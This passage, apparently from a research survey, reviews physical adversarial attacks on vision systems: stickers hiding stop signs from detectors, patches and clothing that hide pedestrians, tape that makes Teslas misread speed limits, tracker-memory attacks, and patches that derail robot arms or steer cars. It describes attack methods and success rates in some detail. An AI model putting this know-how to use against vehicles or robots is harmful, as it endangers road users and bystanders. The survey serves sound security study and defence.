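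Other researchers could not get small stickers to work reliably, but Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) did so in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, using the weights of YOLOv2. YOLOv2 scores five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, and the attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes. While computing the pattern, the team placed the sign at random positions and angles in the scene. They also penalized sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further away.

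The researchers filmed the signs starting from 30 feet away until the signs were out of view. They then ran Faster R-CNN on footage of the same patterns to test whether the attack transferred. The figures are the percentage of frames in which the detector did not find the sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
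| Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

The attack clearly works against YOLOv2, but its transfer depends heavily on the setting. Both sets of figures are hard to interpret exactly, because they count every frame without a detected sign and the paper doesn't report how often the detectors miss an unaltered sign. The version of Faster R-CNN tested also reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, so a moderate drop in confidence was enough for it to miss the sign.

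Eykholt and colleagues also made a sticker that causes false detections. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary.

#### What survived

The 2018 paper supports the October finding. It reports that patterns from the original method were not enough to fool detectors, and that early versions failed once the sign moved within the picture. Both sides therefore agree that a pattern made for a classifier on close crops is a poor test of a detector. The July suggestion that distance might make physical attacks harmless proved wrong for visible patterns, as did the December result that small stickers fail.

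Every pattern that worked physically in the December paper was large and visible, probably more because it had to work from many distances and angles than because it had to get past the detector's box-prediction step. The paper concludes that this step acts as a natural defence, but in its own results a tiny change got past the step when it had to work on only one image. The patterns became large when they had to work across many views, and Athalye and colleagues found a similar effect with classifiers.

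No experiment in this dispute fooled a detector through a camera, over a realistic range of distances, with a change that people could not see.

### Patches on people

People bend, turn and wear different clothes, unlike a stop sign, which is flat, rigid and always the same. Wu and colleagues studied digital and printed patches meant to hide people from detectors. They computed each patch using 10,000 COCO photographs, pasting it onto every person with random changes of brightness, angle and position.

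A patch differs from a faint perturbation mainly in that it concentrates large changes in a small area. A patch that covers 5% of an image and changes the pixels it covers by 100 units has an average change of 5 units over the whole image, less than a perturbation of 8 units everywhere. If the effect is linear in the pixel changes, the faint perturbation could have at least as much effect. But a change of 100 units is far larger than typical camera noise, and the patch moves with the person who wears it.

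The table gives average precision (%) for the "person" class when Wu and colleagues added patches digitally. The last two columns show results for versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone that use features at one scale (C4) or several (FPN).

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, C4 | Faster R-CNN, FPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
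| Made on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN, C4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN, FPN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |

The YOLOv2 patch transfers well. It lowers the FPN detector's score slightly more than the patch made on FPN itself does, although YOLOv2 and FPN have different designs and backbones. Transfer in the other direction is weaker, and the C4 patch lowers YOLOv3's score barely more than a grey rectangle would.

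The grey rectangle controls for the fact that any patch also hides part of the person. On the FPN detector, the rectangle accounts for 32 of the 61 points lost to the YOLOv2 patch, just over half. A study that compares patched images only with clean ones will therefore overstate how much of the damage the pattern causes.

The patches still work when the detector's weights change. When Wu and colleagues trained YOLOv2 again from scratch, the original patch reduced the new version's score to 7.5, lower than the score of the detector used to make it. The patches also affect objects other than people. On Pascal VOC, the "person" patch cut the score for televisions from 75.4 to 12.4, while a grey patch left it at 61.8. Making patches on two or three detectors together helped little. The best of these patches lowered the C4 detector's score by 1.4 points more than the YOLOv2 patch did, but all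 of them did less damage than the YOLOv2 patch to the other three detectors in the table.

#### From the screen to paper and cloth

Patches were less effective when printed than when applied digitally. Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters at 15 places, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. The YOLOv2 patch was again the most effective by average precision, but its strong digital transfer to the FPN detector did not carry over to posters. FPN had lost 61 points to the digital patch but degraded only slightly with the printed one.

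The pattern still mattered, since the same YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down. FCOS, an anchor-free detector, was the most vulnerable to the posters even though none of the patches had been computed on it. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a poster covers the centre of the body, which FCOS relies on to place its boxes. Plain posters did not fool it, so covering the centre can't be the whole explanation.

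To find out where the effect was lost, Wu and colleagues printed ordinary photographs, put paper patches on the people in them, and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" avoided the difficulties of large posters and real bodies, yet the patches worked only slightly better than the posters had. They conclude that the camera causes most of the loss, through pixelation, compression and processing. This fits the earlier finding that blur and JPEG compression destroy more perturbations than changes in lighting do.

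They also printed the patterns on clothing and photographed a wearer at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with patterns made for YOLOv2 kept it from drawing a box around the wearer about 50% of the time. The patterns did not transfer well to other detectors. The clothes fooled FCOS much less often than the posters did, perhaps because a patterned shirt looks more like things in its training photographs.

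Simulating fabric creases while computing the patches made them less effective, both digitally and in print. Wu and colleagues think the extra distortions made the problem too hard to optimize. EOT improves robustness only if the attack can still find a pattern that works across the wider range of views.

#### Patterns that must work frame after frame

Security cameras view people from a steep angle and record continuous video. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns for pedestrians seen from above by roadside and street cameras. The attack combines flat patches pasted on photographs, 3D models of people in random poses, and rendered sequences of a person moving. One part of the loss rewards long runs of consecutive missed detections. In physical tests, *AdvSerial* reports a success rate of 74.8% on YOLOv5 and a drop in the detector's average confidence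 from 84.30% to 39.38%.

The unbroken runs matter because a tracking system can keep following an object through a few missed frames. If a detector misses a person in 74.8% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss them in ten frames in a row only about 5% of the time. If the misses come in long runs, the same overall rate can hide the person for several seconds. But a majority vote over ten frames would usually fail even if the misses were independent. The per-frame rates for stop signs and pedestrians therefore don't determine how often a whole system would fail.

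The clothing poses a problem of its own. Repeating a patch across a garment leaves visible seams, which some defences look for. The usual graphics method lets neighbouring tiles overlap and cuts along the line where their colours differ least, but Huang and colleagues found that this can spoil the attack. They multiply the squared colour difference at each point by

1 + μ · w

where w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the detection loss reacts to a change at that point, and μ sets how much this counts. Suppose μ is 4. A colour difference at the most sensitive point then costs five times as much as the same difference where w is zero, so the cut avoids the parts of the pattern that do most of the work.

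Huang and colleagues say that success in digital simulations does not reliably predict physical success, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the two correlate well. These claims can both be right. In Wu and colleagues' tests, patches that worked better digitally also tended to work better as posters, but every patch was less effective in print, by an amount that depended on the detector. Digital tests may therefore be good enough to choose which patch to print, but measuring its success rate still requires photographs of the printed object.

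## Tests on commercial vehicles

Researchers can use photographs of a printed sign to test how a known detector responds to it. A production car adds a camera, a sign-recognition model and software that its maker keeps secret, and the driver sees only what the car displays. Researchers had tried published sign attacks on at most one car model at a time before Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

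### Four cars on a parking roof

All four cars were 2023 or 2024 models. To protect the makers, the study lists five models, including one decoy (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), and calls the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, so an attacker has five functions to target.

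Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that aim to hide a sign and had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. None of the three had publicly released code, so the team rebuilt them and checked them under the original conditions. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

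The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. On sunny afternoons they put the signs up on an empty rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack on the stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. The cars display a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on the 25 mph sign failed if the limit appeared then. The team drove each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions three times. The patterns were visible stickers, so these tests don't concern imperceptible changes.

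The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed the altered sign every time. In the other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

Those earlier transfer rates did not reliably predict which attack would work on a car. RP2 and SIB each worked at least once, despite rates of 18.9% (the lowest) and 46.1%, while FTE never worked despite a rate of 89.8%. C2's speed-limit function withstood every attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that makers may tune their systems differently for different signs, but they could not inspect the software to check.

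Three runs are too few to estimate any single combination's success rate reliably. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one test out of eight. But probably few of the 28 failed combinations have high success rates, because otherwise some of their 84 runs should have succeeded.

The study estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts sales by all five brands, including the decoy, and assumes that one model represents everything its maker sells. If Toyota is the decoy, the share falls to about 19%.

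### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think the attacks did badly partly because of a design they call spatial memorization, in which a car stores a sign's type and position until it passes that position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there.

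Suppose a car stores a sign after detecting it in a single frame, the sign is in view for 60 frames (three seconds at 20 frames per second), and the result in each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames then has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of hiding it in all 60. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 5% of frames has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once, which is enough for the car to store the sign. Storing signs this way therefore makes hiding attacks less likely to succeed and false-sign attacks more likely to.

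Independence is a strong assumption, because consecutive frames look alike. If all 60 frames always gave the same result, the two probabilities would return to 95% and 5%. Real approaches presumably fall between these extremes. The car may also need more than one frame to store a sign. One second of viewing was enough, but the tests did not establish the minimum.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach distance d into n ranges and measure the attack's success rate per frame, fᵢ, in each. With v as the car's speed and t as the time it needs to store a sign, the chance of hiding a sign from the whole system is

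SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

and the chance of making the system store a false sign is

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

The quantity d/vt is the number of chances the car gets to store the sign. In the example above, a storage time of one frame gives 60 chances. If t is one second, the car gets three chances, and the attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames succeeds 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. The makers do not publish t, so the study averages its results over values from 0.05 to 1 second. It also averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

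The table shows how this affects the three hiding attacks when they target the models used to compute them. The figures are percentages for a printed stop sign up to 30 metres away.

| Attack | Success per frame, average | Success per frame, worst 5-metre range | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hides the sign in every frame from beyond 25 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and failing over one range of distances is enough to make the whole attack fail. The score depends heavily on the assumed storage time. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 about 15% if storing a sign takes a second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

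On six other detectors, the attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, and the average SysHA was 12.6%. RP2 and FTE had higher SysHA scores on these detectors (14.5% and 11.0%) than on the ones they were designed to fool, probably because their success varied less with distance. RP2's average success rate across the six was at least 29.6% in every distance range.

Making a detector report a false stop sign should be much easier than hiding a real one. SIB also has a version that does this. With full access to the model, this version works in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its SysAA is 87.6%, compared with a SysHA of 45.1% for hiding. On the six other detectors, SysAA is 64.2% and SysHA is 12.4%.

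The team did not try false signs on the four cars, so only the formula supports this advantage directly. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University provided some independent support by projecting fake signs in view of a driver-assistance camera made by Mobileye, a major supplier to carmakers. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, 100 milliseconds was long enough for the system to detect a sign, or two frames at 20 frames per second. The system accepted signs of the wrong colour or size but ignored those of the wrong shape. Because the projections imitated real signs, the test shows the effect of a brief false detection, not of a computed perturbation.

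### Other reasons the attacks failed

Memory alone cannot account for the results on the cars.

| Car and sign | Kept the sign in memory for 60 seconds | Attacks that worked, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |

C1 displayed the stop sign under every attack even though it has no such memory, and the only function that failed does have it. The scoring rule may explain some of the failed attacks, since an attack seems to have counted as failed if the car displayed the sign even briefly before passing it. Another likely reason is that the cars' models share too few weaknesses with YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, which is the usual problem in transfer attacks.

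The slow approach also made the cars more likely to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph because the car park allowed no more. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has six times as long to detect the sign. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of preventing detection in any given second. It would prevent detection for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time, but for 4 seconds about 66% of the time. The 6.67% may therefore understate how often the same stickers would work at road speed.

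Comparing 6.67% with 51.6% also mixes two measures, because the original papers averaged over frames while the car test counted whole drives. It is fairer to compare 6.67% with the 12.6% that the SysHA formula gives for unfamiliar detectors. Most of the apparent drop from laboratory to road could then come from how researchers count successes.

### Earlier demonstrations on single cars

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTE and reported success on a commercial car. The team computed patterns on YOLOv5, then drove an unnamed 2021 car that recognizes only speed limits past altered signs with a limit of 40. The car did not display 40 with either the pattern meant to hide the sign or the one meant to cause a wrong reading of any kind. The second result does not show that the car misread the sign, because it would also have failed to display 40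 if it had missed the sign.

Jia and colleagues tried each attack on the car only once, according to Wang and colleagues, who checked with them. In a separate test from a moving vehicle, the hiding pattern fooled YOLOv5 in 96.48% of 824 frames. If frames were independent, a pattern with that success rate would hide a sign in all of 60 frames only about 12% of the time, so one successful drive is weak evidence that the attack is reliable. The later failures on C1 to C4 do not show that it is unreliable either, since the car and the signs were different.

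The paper calls the changes that cause misreadings imperceptible. If they are, this is a rare imperceptible physical attack on a production car. But the paper limits the changes only by penalizing their overall size, which does not measure what people notice.

#### Tesla's wipers and lane detection

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S by Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team had broken into the car's driving computer and studied its software, so they knew far more about the target than Jia and colleagues did. Someone who used the resulting patterns on another car would not need to break into that car first.

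The automatic wipers used a classifier that estimated the probability of moisture on the windscreen from a wide-angle camera's view. An adversarial image made this classifier turn the wipers on. Tesla replied that no driver would encounter this situation, because the researchers had displayed the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen.

In the second attack, the team put three small stickers on the road, and the car steered into the oncoming lane. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the team had first found the lane recognition robust to imperfect markings, probably because Tesla trained it on broken and partly hidden lines. That training may also lead the system to detect a line where there are only stickers. As with road signs, adding something false was easier than hiding something real, but here the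 likely cause is the training data, not spatial memory.

Tesla called this unrealistic as well, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. It did not dispute in that reply that the stickers worked. Researchers from the same lab and Hong Kong Polytechnic University later returned to Tesla's lane detection and its sensitivity to subtle stickers, as Ju (2024) explains in course slides.

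#### Two inches of tape

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the computer security company's test on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which used a Mobileye camera. The researchers designed stickers that fooled their own webcam classifier, and four of these made the Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single two-inch strip of black tape extending the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause the same error.

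When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the car adopted the misread limit and began to accelerate. The researchers braked well before it reached 85 mph.

The tape makes a 3 look more like an 8, and a person could think of that without computing a gradient. If plain tape is enough, the success of the four stickers is weak evidence for McAfee's claim that the computed attack carried over from an open model to a closed one. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Mobileye made a related point, saying that a person could have misread the sign too.

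Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera already handled such cases. A 2020 car with the latest version did not misread the sign in what McAfee calls very limited testing. Mobileye also said that self-driving cars would check their cameras against other data, such as maps built from many vehicles, according to *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, an article archived by News Sniffer.

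The same article says that Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, tricked a Tesla into reading a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Teslas Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* also refers to a self-driving car. The description matches the stop-sign experiment by Eykholt, Song and colleagues, but that experiment fooled research classifiers, not a car's own software.

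### When the memory is the target

In the parked-car test, memory preserved a correct detection, but an attacker may also be able to corrupt what a system has stored. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on multi-object trackers, which follow several people or vehicles through a video and give each a lasting identity.

Older trackers run an object detector on every frame and then link the boxes. The newer type in this study stores a list of numbers, called a track query, for each object and updates it with every frame. The number of queries is limited. Bouzidi and colleagues designed one attack to fill the available places with convincing false objects, so that the tracker drops real ones. Their other attack corrupts the stored queries. If hₜ is an object's list of numbers at frame t, this attack lowers

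cos(hₜ, hₜ₋₁)

so that the tracker no longer matches the object to its own past, and it also shrinks the numbers in hₜ towards zero.

The attacks used projected gradient descent with full access to the tracker and a budget of 8/255. Each perturbation covered a single frame. The table gives results on MOT20, a set of crowded pedestrian videos. The score, HOTA, combines how well a tracker detects objects with how well it preserves their identities. Daedalus is an older attack that makes a detector produce many false boxes and doesn't take the tracker's memory into account.

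| Tracker | No attack | False objects | Corrupted memory | Daedalus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.06 | 42.63 | 40.38 | 42.07 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.56 | 29.64 | 56.68 | 29.25 |
| MeMOTR | 69.61 | 57.67 | 37.70 | 62.51 |
| Samba | 62.49 | 46.85 | 54.91 | 59.86 |
| CO-MOT | 64.31 | 33.37 | 49.28 | 33.49 |

Corrupting MeMOTR's separate long-term memory cuts the tracker's score by almost half, while the Daedalus attack has little effect. But on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, Daedalus does as much damage as the new attacks, so an attacker doesn't always need to target the memory.

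In one example, a false-object attack on frame 10 of a video made MeMOTR lose every pedestrian in frame 11. It did not begin to track them again until frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. At 20 frames per second, that is about three-quarters of a second. A majority vote over several frames would not help much here, because the error persists after the altered frame.

The results fall short of an attack on a car. Bouzidi and colleagues altered digital video and needed the tracker's weights, and they say that reliable transfer between different designs remains an open problem. They also simulated interference with the camera, in which sound blurs the image and electromagnetic signals add coloured stripes. The simulated blur lowered MOTR's score on MOT20 from 55.06 to 36.17, but they did not test either method on real hardware.

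### Malicious use on public roads

In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. The following year, a McAfee researcher said such attacks were 10 to 20 years away from becoming a serious problem, and Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* described them as still academic. These statements are old, and Tesla did not say how it would have recognized an affected customer.

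An attack on a commercial vehicle would be difficult to recognize. Cars sometimes miss signs without any attack, an attentive driver usually corrects the error before it causes harm, and a strip of tape on a sign looks like ordinary vandalism. The attack would also be recorded only if someone connected the car's mistake with the object that caused it.

A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against frequent attacks than against occasional ones. If investigators identified one attack in a hundred, there would be a 37% chance that none had been reported after 100 attacks, and a 5% chance after about 300. If attacks caused many serious crashes, investigators would probably look more closely and identify a larger share.

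A lack of reported attacks would not show that the cars resist them. Perhaps few people have tried, because anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down, which works on every make of car and on human drivers.

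## Experiments on robots and what they imply for robot design

A robot arm may work with nobody watching, so an error in its camera images can turn directly into a wrong movement, whereas a car that misreads a sign usually has a driver who can correct it.

### Changing the image and changing the scene

To make an imperceptible change to the whole image, an attacker has to alter it between the camera and the model. They could break into the robot's software, tamper with the program that handles its images, or intercept frames on their way to a remote computer. A visitor to the room can only add something to the scene, such as a poster, sticker or screen. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assumes this weaker attacker, who can place one patch in the robot's view but can't change the robot's weights, instructions or readings of its own position.

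An attacker who controls a robot's camera stream has less use for imperceptible changes than the work on classifiers might suggest. They could replace the whole picture, with an old recording of an empty table, for example, and if they can also control the motors, they don't need to alter the video at all. A hidden perturbation helps them mainly when a person or a program monitors the video. The digital results at 2/255 or 8/255 therefore describe a risk after a break-in, while the risk from passers-by comes mostly from visible objects. Some attacks change the image without a break-in. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) cites work on two of these, projecting light into the scene and interfering with the camera by laser.

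Early work on robots assumed that an attacker had access to the robot's images. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues studied the object-recognition system of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They made it mislabel objects by adding barely visible noise to its pictures. As a defence, they proposed leaving pictures unclassified if they look too unlike the training data. They left real-world adversarial objects to later research. They also tested only recognition, so the study could not show what a moving robot would do with a wrong label.

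### One bad frame or many

A robot takes new pictures many times a second and corrects its movement as it goes. Suppose an arm is eₜ centimetres off target at frame t, each correction removes a fraction k of the error, and an attack adds a push of bₜ:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₜ + bₜ

If k is 0.2 and one bad frame pushes the arm 1 cm off target, about 0.1 cm of the error is left ten frames later. If every frame adds the same push, the error levels off at b/k, which is 5 cm. If the attack also hides the error from the robot, k is effectively zero, and the arm drifts another centimetre with every frame.

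Real robots behave less regularly than this, but the example shows why a patch can do more harm than a single altered frame. The patch stays in the scene and affects every picture. Later corrections in the loop also can't undo some errors, such as dropping a glass. Some models predict a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from each picture. If the robot carries out ten movements before it looks again, one bad picture affects all ten.

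### Universal patches on robot models

Most recent attacks on robots target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One open model, OpenVLA, passes the image through a vision encoder and feeds the result to a language model, which predicts the next movement. Researchers usually test these models in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting an object in a particular place.

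Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a single visible patch to disrupt any task, including on models they had not used to compute it. The patch is a square that covers about 5% of the picture. The attack mostly ignores the robot's movements and tries to push the encoder's features as far as possible from their values without the patch. The idea is that related models have related features. If a matrix A roughly converts the surrogate's features into the target's, then

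‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here Δz is the shift the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δg is the shift in the target's, σ is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and ε bounds the change in the conversion error. Lu and colleagues report that a linear conversion explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and that the best-matched directions agreed almost perfectly. But σ depends on the worst-matched direction, and if σ is close to zero, the formula guarantees nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

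The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in LIBERO, averaged over 400 runs for the last three rows. One patch comes from a version of OpenVLA trained on simulated tasks, and the other from a version trained on recordings of real robots. The paper labels results for the second patch "physical", but they also come from the simulator.

| Target | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from real recordings |
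|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

OpenVLA-oft and OpenVLA-oft-w are descendants of OpenVLA, fine-tuned with a different method. OpenVLA-oft has a separate model for each of the four sets of tasks, while OpenVLA-oft-w is one model fine-tuned on all four. The patch disables OpenVLA and severely impairs its descendants. A square of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only to 71.7%, so blocking part of the view does not fully explain the collapse.

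Transfer to π0, which has a different architecture and training data, is much weaker. It may be even weaker than the table shows, because the comparison includes no harmless patch for π0. When Han and colleagues put an ordinary-looking patch in view of π0-FAST, a related model, failures rose from 14.5% to 20.8% of runs. That increase is about as large as the 6-point drop that the adversarial patch from simulated data caused on π0. Han and colleagues also tested Lu and colleagues' attack on π0-FAST. The model failed in 26.0% of runs, only about 5 points more than with the harmless patch.

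A patch's effect depends strongly on its size. OpenVLA-oft still completed 79.75% of tasks when a patch made from real recordings covered 3% of the picture, but only 20.75% when the patch covered 10%.

#### The trial on a real robot

Lu and colleagues also tested their patch on a real robot, treating its model as a black box. They ran three tasks with the patch, three times each, and every run failed. If that means nine runs, a patch that causes failure only 72% of the time would still produce nine failures in a row about one time in twenty. They describe the trial as qualitative. They give examples of successful runs without the patch but report neither a success rate for unpatched runs nor a test with a harmless patch.

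Lu and colleagues argue that physical transfer should be harder because real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion. A real robot also smooths its path, and its mechanics can absorb some wrong decisions, whereas a simulated one follows the model's output almost directly. These reasons are plausible. The messier training pictures could explain the gap between the two patches in the table, but smoothing and mechanics can't, because both sets of runs took place in the simulator.

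### Patches that look like ordinary objects

Many adversarial patches look like coloured noise, so someone tidying a workspace might remove them. Han and colleagues made patches that look like ordinary pictures, using a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps. Their method, DURA, adds noise to a normal image, then adjusts each denoising step so the finished picture drives the robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen. It also repeatedly moves the picture back towards the one the generator would have made without the attack.

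DURA has white-box and black-box versions. The black-box version uses only the movements that the model predicts. It is a query attack, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Each update uses 2,048 queries to estimate which direction to change the patch in, and each patch takes 100 updates. That is about 205,000 queries, or nearly six hours at ten queries a second. An attacker could do this with their own copy of the robot, but probably not by querying a stranger's robot while it is in use.

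The table gives the percentage of LIBERO runs that failed, for patches computed on OpenVLA versions trained in simulation and on π0-FAST.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Harmless patch | 39.5 | 20.8 |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0 | 100 |
| DURA, white-box | 100 | 100 |

Han and colleagues count every failed run as a successful attack, so the harmless patch would score 39.5% against OpenVLA. An older query attack that they adapted for comparison scored 42.3%, so it added almost nothing to the effect of a harmless patch. DURA scored 86.0%, which is clearly higher, but its effect should be measured from 39.5% rather than from zero.

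These patches look natural but are not imperceptible, so a person can see one and may still not suspect it, much as people ignore stickers that imitate graffiti. The evidence for this is indirect, because Han and colleagues compare the patches' appearance using six formulas and report no test with human viewers.

The team tested a real Franka robot arm with one fixed camera on putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed the task when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This demonstration covered only one task and gave no success rate, but the arm's recovery suggests that the error lasted only while the patch was in view. In Bouzidi and colleagues' attack on trackers, by contrast, a single altered frame caused errors that continued for many clean frames.

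### Steering a car off its route

A small, sustained error in a driving model can be more useful to an attacker than a crash. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle that drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows patches on a screen at its rear. A camera on the lead vehicle tracks how the car responds, and the system changes the patch to steer the car towards a destination the attacker has chosen.

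Sun and colleagues tested two driving models in the CARLA simulator, a vision-language-action model called SimLingo and a smaller network called TCP. The attack brought each to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. Success fell from 25 of 26 runs with one intersection to 20 of 26 with three. They explain that the car keeps trying to return to its own route, which the attacker has to overcome at every intersection. They attribute most of the failures to the simulation environment, including red lights, narrow roads and software crashes.

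Individual patches were less reliable than the attack as a whole. SimLingo's steering changed in the intended direction after 73.3% of patch changes, but the attack succeeded on 87% of routes. The attacker also has a control loop, and can correct for a patch that didn't work by showing another. A test of one fixed patch could therefore underestimate an attacker who watches and adjusts.

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues computed patches on one version of TCP and used them on two others with different weights and output layers. All three versions had a ResNet-34 backbone. In tests on four routes, one of the two target versions followed the attacker's entire route every time, and the other followed 79% to 100% of it. The paper's text, however, gives 100% for the experiment as a whole. Chen and colleagues similarly found that perturbations transferred better between object detectors with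 the same backbone. The result suggests that a software update may not stop the attack, but it doesn't show whether the patches would work on another company's car.

In the physical test, a small model car was instructed to drive straight ahead indoors while a phone displayed the patches. In one of the two settings, a patch designed to turn the car left changed its average steering angle from 1.4 degrees right to 20.5 degrees left, and one designed to turn it right changed the angle to 13.1 degrees right. The car's input came from a real camera, but the test had no set route and no traffic.

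Weather and light also limited the attack. It led the car along the whole route in 11 of 14 simulated combinations of conditions. Two of the three failures involved heavy rain. In the third, low sunlight reflected off the lead vehicle and changed the patch's colours.

### Why shared open models matter

Perturbations transfer poorly between unrelated models, but this protects a robot only if the attacker has no related model. A company that fine-tunes a public model on private data can keep the new weights secret, but the attacker can still download the original. Wang and colleagues treat this situation as their main threat. They computed patches using only one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, then tested them on the other three. On those three sets, OpenVLA completed 53% to 73% of tasks without an attack, but no more than 10% with any of the seven patches.

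Fine-tuning seems to offer some protection, but a company can't tell in advance how much its own robot will get. The same patch left OpenVLA-oft-w with a success rate of 5.75% and OpenVLA-oft with 43.5%, even though both models derive from the one used to compute the patch.

A shared starting point also makes an attack more worthwhile. If five manufacturers build on one public model, a patch that works on that model may affect all five, and the attacker doesn't need to buy any of their robots. With open weights, the manufacturers can also compute the same patches and test their robots before anyone else does.

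Choosing a less common model offers only partial protection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on π0, two of three attacks had limited effect on tasks outside the set used to develop them. The third, VLA-Hijack, suppresses the model's perception of the robot's own body. It cut π0's success rate on the three other task sets from 85–95% to 8–40%.

### Checks that compare two sources

Several defences check for disagreement between two sources that should agree. For each, it matters most whether its designers tested it against an attacker who knows how it works, a test that defensive distillation failed.

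#### Detection against segmentation

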